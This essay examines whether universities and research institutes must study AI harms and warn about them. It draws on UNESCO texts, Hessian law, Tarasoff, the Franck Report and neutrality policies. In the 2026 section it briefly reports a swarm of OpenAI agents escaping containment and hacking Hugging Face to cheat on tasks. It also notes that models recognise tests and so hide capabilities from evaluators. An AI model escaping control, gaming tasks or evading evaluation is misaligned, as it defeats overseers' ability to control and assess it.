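# The duties of universities and research institutes to study AI harms and warn about them

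## What universities and research institutes can owe the public about AI

Universities and research institutes study artificial intelligence, train many of the people who build it and often take money or computing power from the companies that sell it. Some people argue that this position obliges these institutions to find out what harm AI systems do or could do, tell the public, protect researchers who speak up, and keep their own experiments from adding to the harm. The harms range from a chatbot's bad medical advice to the loss of human control over advanced systems. Hardly anyone denies that a scientist who sees a danger may say so, but people disagree about how much responsibility the institution itself bears.

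### The bodies and who runs them

A public university gets its legal existence and much of its money from a state. It also receives fees and research grants. Under Land Hessen's *Hessisches Hochschulgesetz* (2021), most state universities and colleges in Hesse, Germany, are both public-law corporations and state institutions. A senate and a presidium run them under the state's supervision. A private university such as Stanford is a separate corporation, and its trustees have final authority. Its money comes from fees, gifts, an endowment and grants, many of which are from government.

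Independent institutes are not part of any university. Most are nonprofits with small boards, and a few foundations may supply nearly the whole budget, which leaves the institutes independent of ministries but open to pressure from donors. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are part of a ministry, so taxpayers fund them and ministers can redirect their work. National academies, such as the Royal Society in London and the US National Academy of Sciences, are self-governing societies that elect their own members. They advise governments, which fund much of their work through grants and contracts.

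These arrangements determine who can speak for an institution and who can stop it from speaking. An academy exists largely to give advice, so issuing a public warning is close to its normal work. A university president speaks for thousands of scholars who may disagree with one another. This is one reason some universities have adopted institutional neutrality, a policy of taking no official position on public controversies outside their mission.

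### Whose duty, and what kind

An institutional obligation is one that the governing body has to meet through its spending, rules and public statements. A university can fail to meet such an obligation even when all its professors behave well, for example if nobody's job includes looking at a hazard. Individuals also fail at universities with sound policies, as when a professor withholds an alarming result.

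Duties also differ in whether and how they are enforced. Courts or public authorities can enforce a legal duty. A professional duty comes from the codes and customs of an occupation, and those who breach it face discipline or lost standing. For example, members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large international society of computer scientists, accept a code of ethics that requires them to report signs that a system may cause harm. A moral duty needs no enforcer, but anyone who asserts one has to give reasons, usually that the institution knows things other people don't or that the public funds it. Most claims about universities' duties on AI are moral claims, though saying that universities "must" act can obscure this.

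The debate concerns four duties that people often conflate. The duty to study is the claimed obligation to investigate the harms of AI, even when no sponsor asks for it. The duty to warn is the claimed obligation to tell those at risk, the authorities or the public about a harm one has good reason to expect. The duty to protect those who warn means ensuring that members don't lose their jobs, funding or standing for speaking out. The duty not to cause harm covers the institution's own research, including its experiments on people, the tools it releases and the dangerous details it publishes.

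A single finding can involve all of these duties. Suppose a doctoral student at a university hospital discovers that a popular chatbot gives painkiller doses that would be lethal when users phrase the question in a roundabout way, and that the same phrasing defeats its safeguards against explaining how to make poisons. The student could find the flaw only because the hospital allowed months of work on a question that no sponsor was paying for. Patients are already using the chatbot, so someone has to tell the company, the medicines regulator and perhaps the patients. The company also funds the student's laboratory, so the student will need protection if the company complains. Publishing the exact phrasing would let other scientists check the result, but it would also help people who want to make poisons.

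Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to choose their questions, publish their results and speak publicly without punishment by their employer, their sponsor or the state. New Zealand defines it in statute, and the University of Auckland reproduces the definition in *Freedom of expression and academic freedom in New Zealand*. It includes the freedom "to question and test received wisdom" and to engage in research, and the institution holds the right along with its staff and students. Because scholars are free to study AI harms or something else, a university that accepts a duty to study those harms can't simply order its professors to take up the subject. It has to create posts, funds and laboratories for scholars who choose to work on it.

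### Two meanings of AI safety

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes two conceptions of the field that universities and research institutes would be studying. Under the broad one, the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms include bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy, as well as AI-assisted terrorism and systems that escape control. Under the narrow one, the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that researchers often profess the broad conception but work with the narrow one.

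One argument for the broad meaning is that it explains what the field's typical projects have in common. Another is that it would probably reduce more harm, because funders and policymakers would judge each project on its merits. But it leaves out work on whether those who wield AI hold their power legitimately, and work on justice for people whom a system has already injured, because neither is mainly about preventing harm.

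The choice between the broad and narrow meanings of "AI safety" changes how a given university is judged. One with a large group on algorithmic bias and nobody working on loss of control has done a good deal of safety work under the broad meaning but none under the narrow one. The broad meaning suits a discussion of public duties better, since people in danger are owed a warning whatever sort of AI system endangers them. However, it also lets an institution take credit for work it was doing anyway and never look at the largest risks. The public learns little from hearing that a university "does AI safety" unless it also hears which harms the work covers.

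### What governments and the United Nations have written down

In November 2017 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers, replacing one from 1974. UNESCO's Director-General sent it to governments in *Certified copy of the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (Azoulay, 2018) and asked them to pass it on to private employers, universities and funders. It applies to the institutions responsible for research and to all researchers, whatever the legal status of their employer (paragraph 2), so it covers scientists at AI companies as well as professors.

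Most of the relevant text is in paragraph 16. Part (a)(iii) covers science and technology that undermine human welfare, dignity and human rights, or that are "dual use", meaning usable for serious harm as well as for good. In such cases researchers may withdraw from a project on grounds of conscience, and they have the "right and responsibility to express themselves freely on and to report these concerns". The paragraph does not specify to whom or how soon they should report.

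Part (b)(i) of the same paragraph gives those who employ, fund or govern researchers "equivalent responsibilities and rights", provided that these do not impede the researchers' own. Read literally, this means that the university itself has a responsibility to report dangers and may not speak in a way that stifles its members. Part (b)(ii) adds a duty to set up protective mechanisms, such as ethics review boards, and to ensure that researchers are safe from retribution. An institution that thinks it must depart from any of this should specify the cases "as explicitly and narrowly as possible".

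Under paragraph 32, governments should ensure that the managers of scientific establishments "take due note of warnings of new (or possible new) hazards", in particular those from their own researchers, and act accordingly. This is a health and safety provision, but it covers everyone the research is likely to affect. Under paragraph 38, governments should ensure that any restriction on publishing is strictly minimal and written into the terms of employment, and that researchers know how to appeal.

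The text also includes a duty not to cause harm, in the form of a requirement to minimise harm to living research subjects and the environment, but it contains no explicit duty to study harms. The closest provision is paragraph 5(d), on independent ethics committees that assess scientific and technological developments, but it gives states the task of supporting those committees. Anyone who holds that universities must look for AI harms therefore has to argue for it on other grounds.

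The Recommendation does not bind universities either. IYBSSD2022's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers 1/10* (2020) described it as a text that should inspire states and researchers "without having the status of law". Governments took on mostly procedural duties. UNESCO's constitution obliges them to submit the text to their competent authorities within a year, and LSE's *The UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers will transform working conditions* (2020) mentions a check every four years.

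*General comment No. 25* (2020), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, interprets Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protects everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The duties fall on states. In paragraph 43 the Committee listed universities among those who might interfere with other people's rights and whom states therefore have to watch. It also told states to ensure that private investment does not unduly influence the direction of research or restrict researchers' freedom, and in paragraph 59 it recalled the research that tobacco companies had supported. Under paragraph 50, scientists have in principle a right to publish, and contractual limits on that right must be reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest.

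The Committee came closest to stating a duty to warn in paragraphs 17 and 57. It said that information about the risks of science and technology should be accessible to everyone without discrimination, and that in controversial cases the risks "should be made public" so that society can decide whether to accept them. This reflects the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a possible unacceptable harm before the science is certain. The Committee counted a harm as unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequate consideration of the rights of the people affected. But it applied the principle more readily to the uses of science than to research itself, because limits on research freedom need a strict justification. Precaution is therefore a weaker argument for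 closing a university AI laboratory than for restricting a product.

The Committee also described something like a duty to study, which falls on states as funders. In paragraphs 61 and 62 it observed that private funders may overlook research that matters for people's rights but promises no profit, as happened with neglected diseases, and it told states to fund such work. The same reasoning could easily extend to AI harms that no company wants to measure, though the Committee did not make that connection. Its remarks on AI, in paragraphs 73 to 75, concern inequality and discrimination, and it asked states to require human rights due diligence from non-state actors, especially big technology companies.

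*Innovating in uncharted terrain*, by Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, classifies the General Comment as a non-binding pronouncement. The Covenant itself binds the states that have ratified it. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, has signed but never ratified it.

### Whether any law obliges a university to warn

Hesse comes close to having such a law. Under section 1(3) of its higher education act, everyone engaged in research and teaching at a university must consider the consequences of scientific knowledge. If they learn of research results that could seriously endanger health, life or peaceful coexistence in irresponsible hands, above all in their own field, they should inform their faculty council, the senate or the presidium. The German verb is *sollen*, which administrative lawyers usually read as an obligation with room for exceptions in unusual cases.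 So a computer scientist in Darmstadt who learns of a method for turning AI models into weapons should normally report it. However, the report goes to a body inside the university, and the clause does not specify what that body should do next, so it could file the report without telling anyone.

According to Wissenschaftsmanagement Online, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1978 that a Hessian clause on reflecting and informing was compatible with the Basic Law, the German constitution, which guarantees freedom of research. The ruling weakens the objection that any legal duty to report dangers violates academic freedom, at least where the duty is as mild as this one.

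The New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) says that the country's universities "accept a role as critic and conscience of society". This wording does not specify what would trigger a warning or who would have a right to receive one. Universities have a firmer obligation to protect academic freedom and freedom of expression. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Academic freedom and freedom of expression*, a 2025 amendment gives university councils a duty to protect and promote both.

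Neither provision gives a university itself a general legal duty to warn the public about a technology. They cover only two jurisdictions, and a statute elsewhere may go further.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signatories. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations on September 15, Connor Martin described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a contained environment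 that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Anthropic reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its model Claude for research that could aid in building bioweapons. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed the claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. As Martin pointed out, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. The people giving these warnings mostly worked, or had worked, for firms with a great deal of money at stake, which raised the question of what researchers without that stake had been doing. Those researchers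 had also seen less of the evidence, because even when the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research wrote a postmortem on the Hugging Face attack, the agents they were studying belonged to OpenAI.

### Where the views part

Some people hold that institutions should routinely investigate AI harms and speak about them in their own name. Others reply that a university that takes sides makes it harder for its own members to dissent, and that it does more good by staying neutral and defending any member who gives a warning. Another dispute is whether institutions should work with AI companies, which brings access and money but reduces independence. Much of the disagreement is over facts, including how much outsiders can see of a company's models, whether the company's money changes what academics study and say, and whether review boards, which vet research before it starts, notice dangers to people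 outside the experiment. People also disagree about when researchers should publish dangerous results, and whether anyone acts on warnings from researchers or academies.

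## The case that institutions must study AI harms and speak out themselves

With no explicit duty to study harms in the UNESCO Recommendation, the case that institutions must both study AI harms and warn about them is mainly a moral one. Its parts are scattered over the work of several writers, and put together they come to four premises:

1. Universities and research institutes know things about the dangers of AI, or could find them out, that the people at risk can't.
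2. They can investigate and speak at a cost they can bear.
3. The public pays for much of their work and trusts what they say.
4. No other source independent of the AI companies will do the job well enough.

If all four hold, these institutions ought to study AI harms and tell the public what they find, in their own name as well as through their professors. The reasoning is similar to that behind a duty to rescue. A passer-by who sees a child drowning and can save it by getting their clothes wet has to do so, especially if nobody else is there.

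### Testing the premises

Universities' claim to special knowledge is weakest for the most capable AI systems, and they can hardly have a duty to reveal what they have no means of knowing. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, report that companies produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. In 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

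But much of the harm happens after release, in hospitals, courts and hiring offices, where academics can study it. Lack of access is not always the obstacle either. In *Artificial Intelligence, Social Responsibility, and the Roles of the University*, Bosch, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that researchers used to build image-recognition systems. More than 300 research papers had used it before researchers discovered that pictures of people with lighter skin carried more pleasant labels, even though the data had been available to check all along. So the second half of the premise, about what institutions could find out, is the stronger one, and it supports a duty to study more than a duty to warn.

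The cost of studying AI harms varies enormously. Auditing a dataset takes a few salaries, but no university can match the computing power of the largest firms, so Chesterman and Loy want universities to pool theirs. Speaking out can also put funding at risk. Chesterman and Loy point out that research funding in the United States has recently been used to enforce ideological compliance. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), so an American university that warned of such risks would be contradicting the head of the government that pays for much of its research. A rich private university can afford to lose funding more easily than a small state college, so a duty that depends on what an institution can bear should weigh more heavily on the rich one.

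Public trust is a better ground for this duty than public funding. If people take experts' silence as a sign that all is well, an institution that withholds a worrying result misleads them, whoever paid for the work. The funding argument is weaker because taxpayers might reasonably feel repaid by teaching and medical care, and it would not bind an institute that lives on private gifts. Boyd (2026) makes a civic version of the funding argument in *Public University Boards and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, describing the public university as where "the State does her thinking". Boyd, who also works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, suggests that accounting professors and computer scientists work out how third parties could audit AI companies' safety plans.

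The premise that nobody else will do the job is false if taken literally, since Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models. But both answer to governments, and neither could cover every harm from biased hiring software to loss of control. A more modest claim is still defensible, that society needs more than one independent assessment of the danger and can't rely on governments to keep providing theirs.

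### Companies that warn about their own products

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for caution, regulation and independent testing of models before release. Universities may seem to have little to add if the companies that make AI are themselves warning about it.

Critics usually reply by questioning the companies' motives, given their planned share sales. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, argued in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026) that a reputation for safety would draw investors and chipmakers to the biggest firms and block smaller rivals, like "a wall or a moat". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as military AI systems that help to kill people.

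In response, Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press, whose story both outlets carried, that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, noted that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The pause is a fair reply to the charge of insincerity because pausing costs money.

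Even if every AI executive were sincere, companies would still choose which dangers to disclose, when to disclose them and how much of the evidence to show. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, so outsiders who see only what the company releases can't easily tell candour from advertising. OpenAI's representatives seem to accept some of this, since ABC News reported their view that the laboratories need independent auditors if the government won't regulate. Universities are an obvious candidate to train and employ those auditors.

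### A duty to warn that began at a university

The best-known legal duty to warn comes from a case against a university. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a hospital of the University of California at Berkeley, told a therapist there that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the staff could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' complaint, the therapist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they let him go when he seemed rational. The head of psychiatry then ordered staff to destroy the therapist's notes and take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

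In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The ruling allowed the victim's parents to sue the therapists and their employer, the Regents who govern the university, but it didn't settle whether anyone had been negligent. The idea spread widely. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 US states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect and 17 more that permit therapists to disclose a threat.

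Under the common law, people have no duty to control others or to warn of what they may do unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim. The court found that the relationship between therapist and patient qualified. The campus police had heard about the same threat, but the court found that they didn't owe Tarasoff a warning because they had no such relationship.

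This makes it harder to derive a university's duty from what its researchers know, because a university usually has no special relationship with the public or with a company whose model is dangerous. It does have one with patients in its own hospital, so the comparison works well for a hospital that learns a chatbot is recommending lethal painkiller doses to its patients. It might also work for a system that a university laboratory built and released.

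The comparison weakens again when nobody can identify the victim in advance. A young offender in Alameda County's custody had said that he would kill a child in the neighbourhood if released, but not which child. The county released him, and he killed a boy who lived nearby. According to LexPlug's *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the case established that a public body has a duty to warn only if the threat concerns a specific or readily identifiable victim. A judge in the later California case *Barry v. Turek* quoted the *Thompson* court's description of the offender's statement as "a generalized threat to a segment of the population". Justice Tobriner, who had written the Tarasoff opinion, contested the rule in his dissent in the Supreme Court of California's *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980).

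Most AI dangers, like the threat in Alameda, have no identifiable victim. If a model helps novices make a pathogen, warning the potential victims would do little good. Tarasoff could have stayed away from Poddar, but a shopkeeper who hears about the pathogen can do little to protect himself. Still, courts require a named victim largely for practical reasons, because it limits liability and makes clear whom to warn. Morally, a danger to a thousand strangers matters at least as much as a danger to one named woman. When the danger is diffuse, the warning has to go to people with power over the system, and to the public that can press them to use it.

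A duty to warn that binds only those who know of a danger can also discourage them from looking for one. Lior would extend the duty to AI companies whose users reveal violent plans, but cautions that a broad version might tempt companies to stop monitoring, since ignorance could release them from the obligation. Universities face the same temptation, because a laboratory that never tests for a hazard never has to report one. The Tarasoff majority addressed this problem by including dangers that a competent therapist should have recognised. Justice Mosk disagreed with that part of the ruling. He supported the result only because the therapists had actually predicted the killing, and asked what the professional standards could be when psychiatrists' predictions of violence were so unreliable. Forecasters of AI harm have no settled standards either. It is therefore better to argue openly for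 a duty to study AI harms than to impose one indirectly through what institutions "should have known".

### The atomic scientists

Physics offers a more encouraging precedent. On June 11, 1945, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the University of Chicago branch of the atomic bomb project, completed *The Franck Report*, a secret memorandum for the government (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They disclaimed any authority on national or international policy, but claimed a duty to speak because events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They also wrote that scientists had once been able to disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but could no longer do so because of the scale of this danger. This second reason, responsibility for the use of one's discoveries, applies to people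 who build AI systems and much less to academics who only study them.

The Franck Report's forecast was good. It predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations might need three or four years to catch up with the United States. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The report recommended showing the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before considering its use against Japan. The government didn't take this advice. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the committee advising President Truman reaffirmed on June 21, 1945, that it saw no alternative to using the bomb. The public couldn't read the report until early 1946, and the authorities censored parts of that version. Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace,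 noted that the questions it raised about controlling nuclear material were still unresolved sixty years later.

It isn't clear whether the laboratory or its scientists gave the warning. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes the group as the laboratory's own committee, formed after Arthur Compton, who headed the project in Chicago, briefed the staff on the government's plans. Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes it as founded by a group of scientists around James Franck. The University of Chicago itself did not warn anyone in either account. The laboratory contributed by telling its staff what was going on and letting them write to Washington.

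After the war the scientists built new organisations rather than waiting for their universities. They formed a federation that lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress enacted in 1946. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the memorandum, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) treats the memorandum as part of the magazine's prehistory. The episode supports the idea that rare knowledge creates a duty, and that an employer can help people fulfil it, but offers little support for the claim that the university must speak in its own name. The University of Chicago's Kalven Report of 1967 took the opposite view, that the university should generally stay neutral on political and social issues.

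### Who makes the case today

Bosch and colleagues, thirteen academics mostly at the University of Illinois, give individuals and institutions different jobs. Individual academics should advise governments and help regulators audit AI systems, and universities should count that work towards promotion and tenure. The university itself should bring together officials, companies and communities, and use its prestige to get a hearing for people whom AI systems have harmed or ignored. Bosch and colleagues contrast this with "technocratic governance", in which policies reflect only what technical experts think. On this view, a university gives others a platform more than it issues its own warnings. That may be easier to reconcile with neutrality, though choosing who gets the platform is also a way of taking sides.

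Other writers reach similar conclusions from opposite starting points. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Paić and Serkin (2025) argue that because universities are at the forefront of AI development, they have a unique responsibility to lead in exploring its risks and to share what they know about dangers and misuse. Chesterman and Loy think universities have lost the lead for good, so they should become "ethical and epistemic counterweights to private interests", auditing the models that scientists use and scrutinising what industry claims about its products. The figures on who builds notable models support Chesterman and Loy's account. Their argument is also safer because it doesn't depend on universities staying in the lead. Chesterman and Loy both hold posts in the administration of the National University of Singapore, so the idea has some support among people who run universities.

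The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) sets out separate duties for individuals and organisations. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16 issued it on June 2, 2026. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's world body, has endorsed it, and 2,616 people have signed it.

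The working group asks individual mathematicians to explain AI-assisted results to the public, above all in their own subfields, where few others can judge whether a result is deep or trivial. It also asks them to assess the ethical consequences of their research and, if necessary, withdraw from harmful work. It says mathematical organisations and non-profit funders should build expertise, prepare to step in when someone announces a major result by unusual means, and support laboratories that don't depend on industry for money or management. They should also help academics get legal representation when they negotiate with companies. Funders should consider the declaration's values when they assess joint projects with industry, but the text sets no spending target, unlike the proposal that companies and public funders devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety.

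Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the working group tells policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It says governments should consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases. It also wants companies to respect the freedom of conscience of employees and collaborators who speak openly about corporate policies. The declaration is a limited model for a public duty to warn, though, because it is mainly about the health of mathematics. The working group calls warfare, mass surveillance and the undermining of democracy grave ethical concerns, and fears that mathematicians who do nothing may become complicit, but it doesn't ask mathematics departments to investigate those harms.

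### A warning that governments commissioned

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is an attempt to let scientists warn together. World leaders mandated the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, and this second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it and took ultimate responsibility. More than 30 people wrote it, most of them from universities and research institutes. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, and the published list includes China but not the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute ran the secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the text.

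Some of what they reported amounts to a warning. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers might miss dangerous capabilities before release. Yet the report makes no specific policy recommendations. According to a disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or the governments that supported it. No university has endorsed it as an institution, either. That restraint probably made it easier for nominees of rival governments to work on one text, but it also left readers to decide for themselves how to respond to the warning.

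### Disagreement and error

Academics can warn about a danger without agreeing on what to do about it, which answers the objection that they disagree too much to warn about anything. The physicists disagreed about what to do with the atomic bomb. Five days after Franck's group finished its memorandum, the Science Panel (1945), which included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that scientists had an obligation to the nation to use the weapons to help save American lives. But both groups saw that the way the United States introduced the bomb would affect its relations with other powers, and the panel wanted Russia, France and China to hear about the weapon before anyone used it.

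Disagreement about AI often extends to how likely the worst outcomes are. The senior advisers to Bengio and colleagues included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards it as a normal technology. A joint text can still report experimental findings and the range of informed opinion. But the objection does hold against an institution that announces a single verdict on the likelihood of catastrophe, because that would hide the range of opinion.

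The other objection is that a warning may be wrong. Psychiatrists' organisations told the court in Tarasoff that therapists predict far more violence than occurs. The Supreme Court of California replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. Some arithmetic shows why that reply was plausible and why it applies poorly to AI. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss that a warning would avert and *C* the harm done by a false alarm. A warning is worth giving when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). For a therapist, *C* is a damaged relationship with a patient and *L* is a life. If the life counts 99 times as much, a warning is worth giving when the probability of danger is above one percent.

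With AI the possible catastrophe is far larger, but *L* counts only the harm that people would prevent because of the warning, which may be small if nobody acts. *C* grows as well, because each false alarm makes listeners less likely to believe the next one, and governments that act too early may, as Bengio and colleagues note, entrench measures that don't work. Enormous stakes therefore don't justify a public alarm however weak the evidence. A private report to a regulator who can act passes the test much more easily, since it is more likely to prevent harm and does less damage if it is mistaken. The court also refused to judge therapists by hindsight and asked only whether they had used the skill and care normal in their profession. A university that published its evidence and its degree of confidence could fairly ask to be judged the same way.

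False reassurance can do as much damage as false alarm, and it attracts less blame. An institute that tests a model and announces that it found nothing may have got that result only because the model recognised the test. Annual assessments also become outdated. In the year before the 2026 report, the tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from those taking a programmer under ten minutes to those taking about half an hour. The advice from Leiden carries a similar risk. Three months after the mathematicians told policymakers not to believe the hype, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). A minister who had taken the slogan as a forecast would have been badly misled. The advice to ask mathematicians instead of reading press releases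 held up better, because the dispute that followed was about whose work the solution had drawn on.

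## The case that institutions should stay neutral and protect members who warn

Supporters of institutional neutrality can accept most of the argument for a duty to warn. They object when the university itself, not just its scientists, announces that the danger is real or that governments should act on it.

### The Kalven Report

The standard text on institutional neutrality is the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967). A faculty committee of seven, chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven, wrote it while students were protesting against the Vietnam War. The committee saw the university's mission as discovering, improving and spreading knowledge, and said that a good university, "like Socrates, will be upsetting". But it left criticism to individual professors and students, writing that the university is "the home and sponsor of critics; it is not itself the ...".

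People join a university to teach, study and do research, and they don't have to share any political aim. The committee therefore argued that a university cannot reach a collective position without inhibiting dissent. Suppose that 60 percent of a university's computer scientists want governments to halt the training of more powerful models, 40 percent oppose a halt, and the university publicly endorses one. The 40 percent now disagree with their employer's official position, and a junior researcher among them who hopes for promotion may keep quiet. The public then hears less of the minority view, which could be the correct one.

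In exchange for this silence, the committee wanted professors and students to be as free as possible to take part in politics as individuals, and it obliged the university to provide a forum for candid discussion. It set a "heavy presumption" against the university taking positions, which is weaker than a ban, and made two exceptions. When society or part of it threatens the university's mission and its values of free inquiry, the university must defend itself as an institution. And when it owns property, receives funds or awards honours, it acts as a body whatever it decides, so in exceptional cases it should carefully assess whether its conduct is compatible with "paramount social values". George Stigler, an economist on the committee, disagreed with the part about property and funds. He wanted the university to do business honourably but never use its business to promote moral or political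 values.

### Harvard and the professors' association

Harvard's leaders adopted their own policy in May 2024, after a faculty working group consulted more than 1,000 people. In *Institutional Voice*, Garber, Manning and colleagues told the university that its leaders should not issue official statements on public matters that don't directly affect its core function. Noah Feldman, who co-chaired the group, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When should Harvard speak out?* (2024) that Harvard couldn't be neutral about its own academic values. He also gave a reason for restraint that differed from Chicago's, saying the university should speak only where it has expertise as an institution.

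In guidance on the policy, Harvard University explained that "core function" means the work of running a university, such as admissions, hiring and the protection of academic freedom. It doesn't extend to every subject a school knows about, so employing many people who understand AI doesn't give Harvard grounds to issue official warnings about it. The School of Public Health shouldn't officially endorse or oppose a health insurance law. By the same logic, the engineering school shouldn't endorse a law on frontier models, even if all its professors favour one.

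The guidance still allows a lot of public speech. A Harvard research centre may publish a report that recommends a policy, provided the recommendation draws on evidence and academic reasoning. So a centre that found a chatbot recommending lethal doses could publish the finding and call for the product's withdrawal. Its director may also write a newspaper article as an individual. Deans and vice provosts have less freedom, because under the guidance they should presume that people will take their words as official. An AI expert who becomes a dean is therefore less free to speak publicly, even though more people would listen.

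In *On Institutional Neutrality* (2025), the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), the main professional association of US academics, took a middle position, holding that neutrality is neither necessary for academic freedom nor incompatible with it. The AAUP rejected the Chicago committee's claim that a university can't take a collective position without inhibiting dissent, and pointed out that the committee had itself reached a collective position while one member publicly disagreed with part of it. On this view, whether official statements silence anyone is an empirical question that depends on how the university treats dissenters.

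The association was more favourable to statements by departments, which know their subjects better than a president does. It warned that banning such statements could deprive society of "the collective voice of experts". But it thought that dissenters, especially those without tenure, would feel more pressure to conform in a department than in a whole university, so it suggested anonymous voting. A computer science department that voted anonymously on a warning about AI and published the split would answer much of the Chicago objection, because the public would learn how many experts disagreed without learning who they were.

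### How far neutrality has spread

Reason reported that only eight North American colleges had neutrality policies before the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Heterodox Academy's *Institutional Statement Neutrality Database* counted at least 148 by the end of 2024, and *The Institutional Neutrality Myth* (Soucek, 2026) cites the group's more recent figure of over 160. Most of the growth seems to have come in 2024. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which also advocates neutrality, counted only 30 because it treats a university system with several campuses as one institution. The College Fix's *Fewer than 1 in 10 universities have institutional neutrality policies* noted that the United States has more than 2,600 four-year colleges, so the adopters are a small share on either count, though they include Harvard and Stanford.

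The campaign group Alumni For Free Speech found that 18 percent of 178 British universities had formally committed to neutrality (Times Higher Education, *Fifth of UK universities publicly embrace ‘political neutrality’*, 2026). Among the 24 research universities of the Russell Group, the number with such a commitment rose from three to seven in two years. All these counts come from groups that want more universities to commit to neutrality, and some of the British universities promise only that they will not "normally" take a position.

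### Whether a danger to everyone counts as a danger to the university

The Chicago exception for threats to the university's mission covers human extinction only if it is read literally, on the ground that extinction would end free inquiry. That reading would also cover nuclear war, yet the committee wrote five years after the Cuban missile crisis and did not suggest that the university take a position on nuclear weapons. The cases of self-defence it cited were political attacks on universities, such as the legislative inquiries of the 1940s and 1950s. If the exception covered everything that might kill everyone, universities could also take sides on war, pandemics and climate change, and the neutrality rule would restrict them very little.

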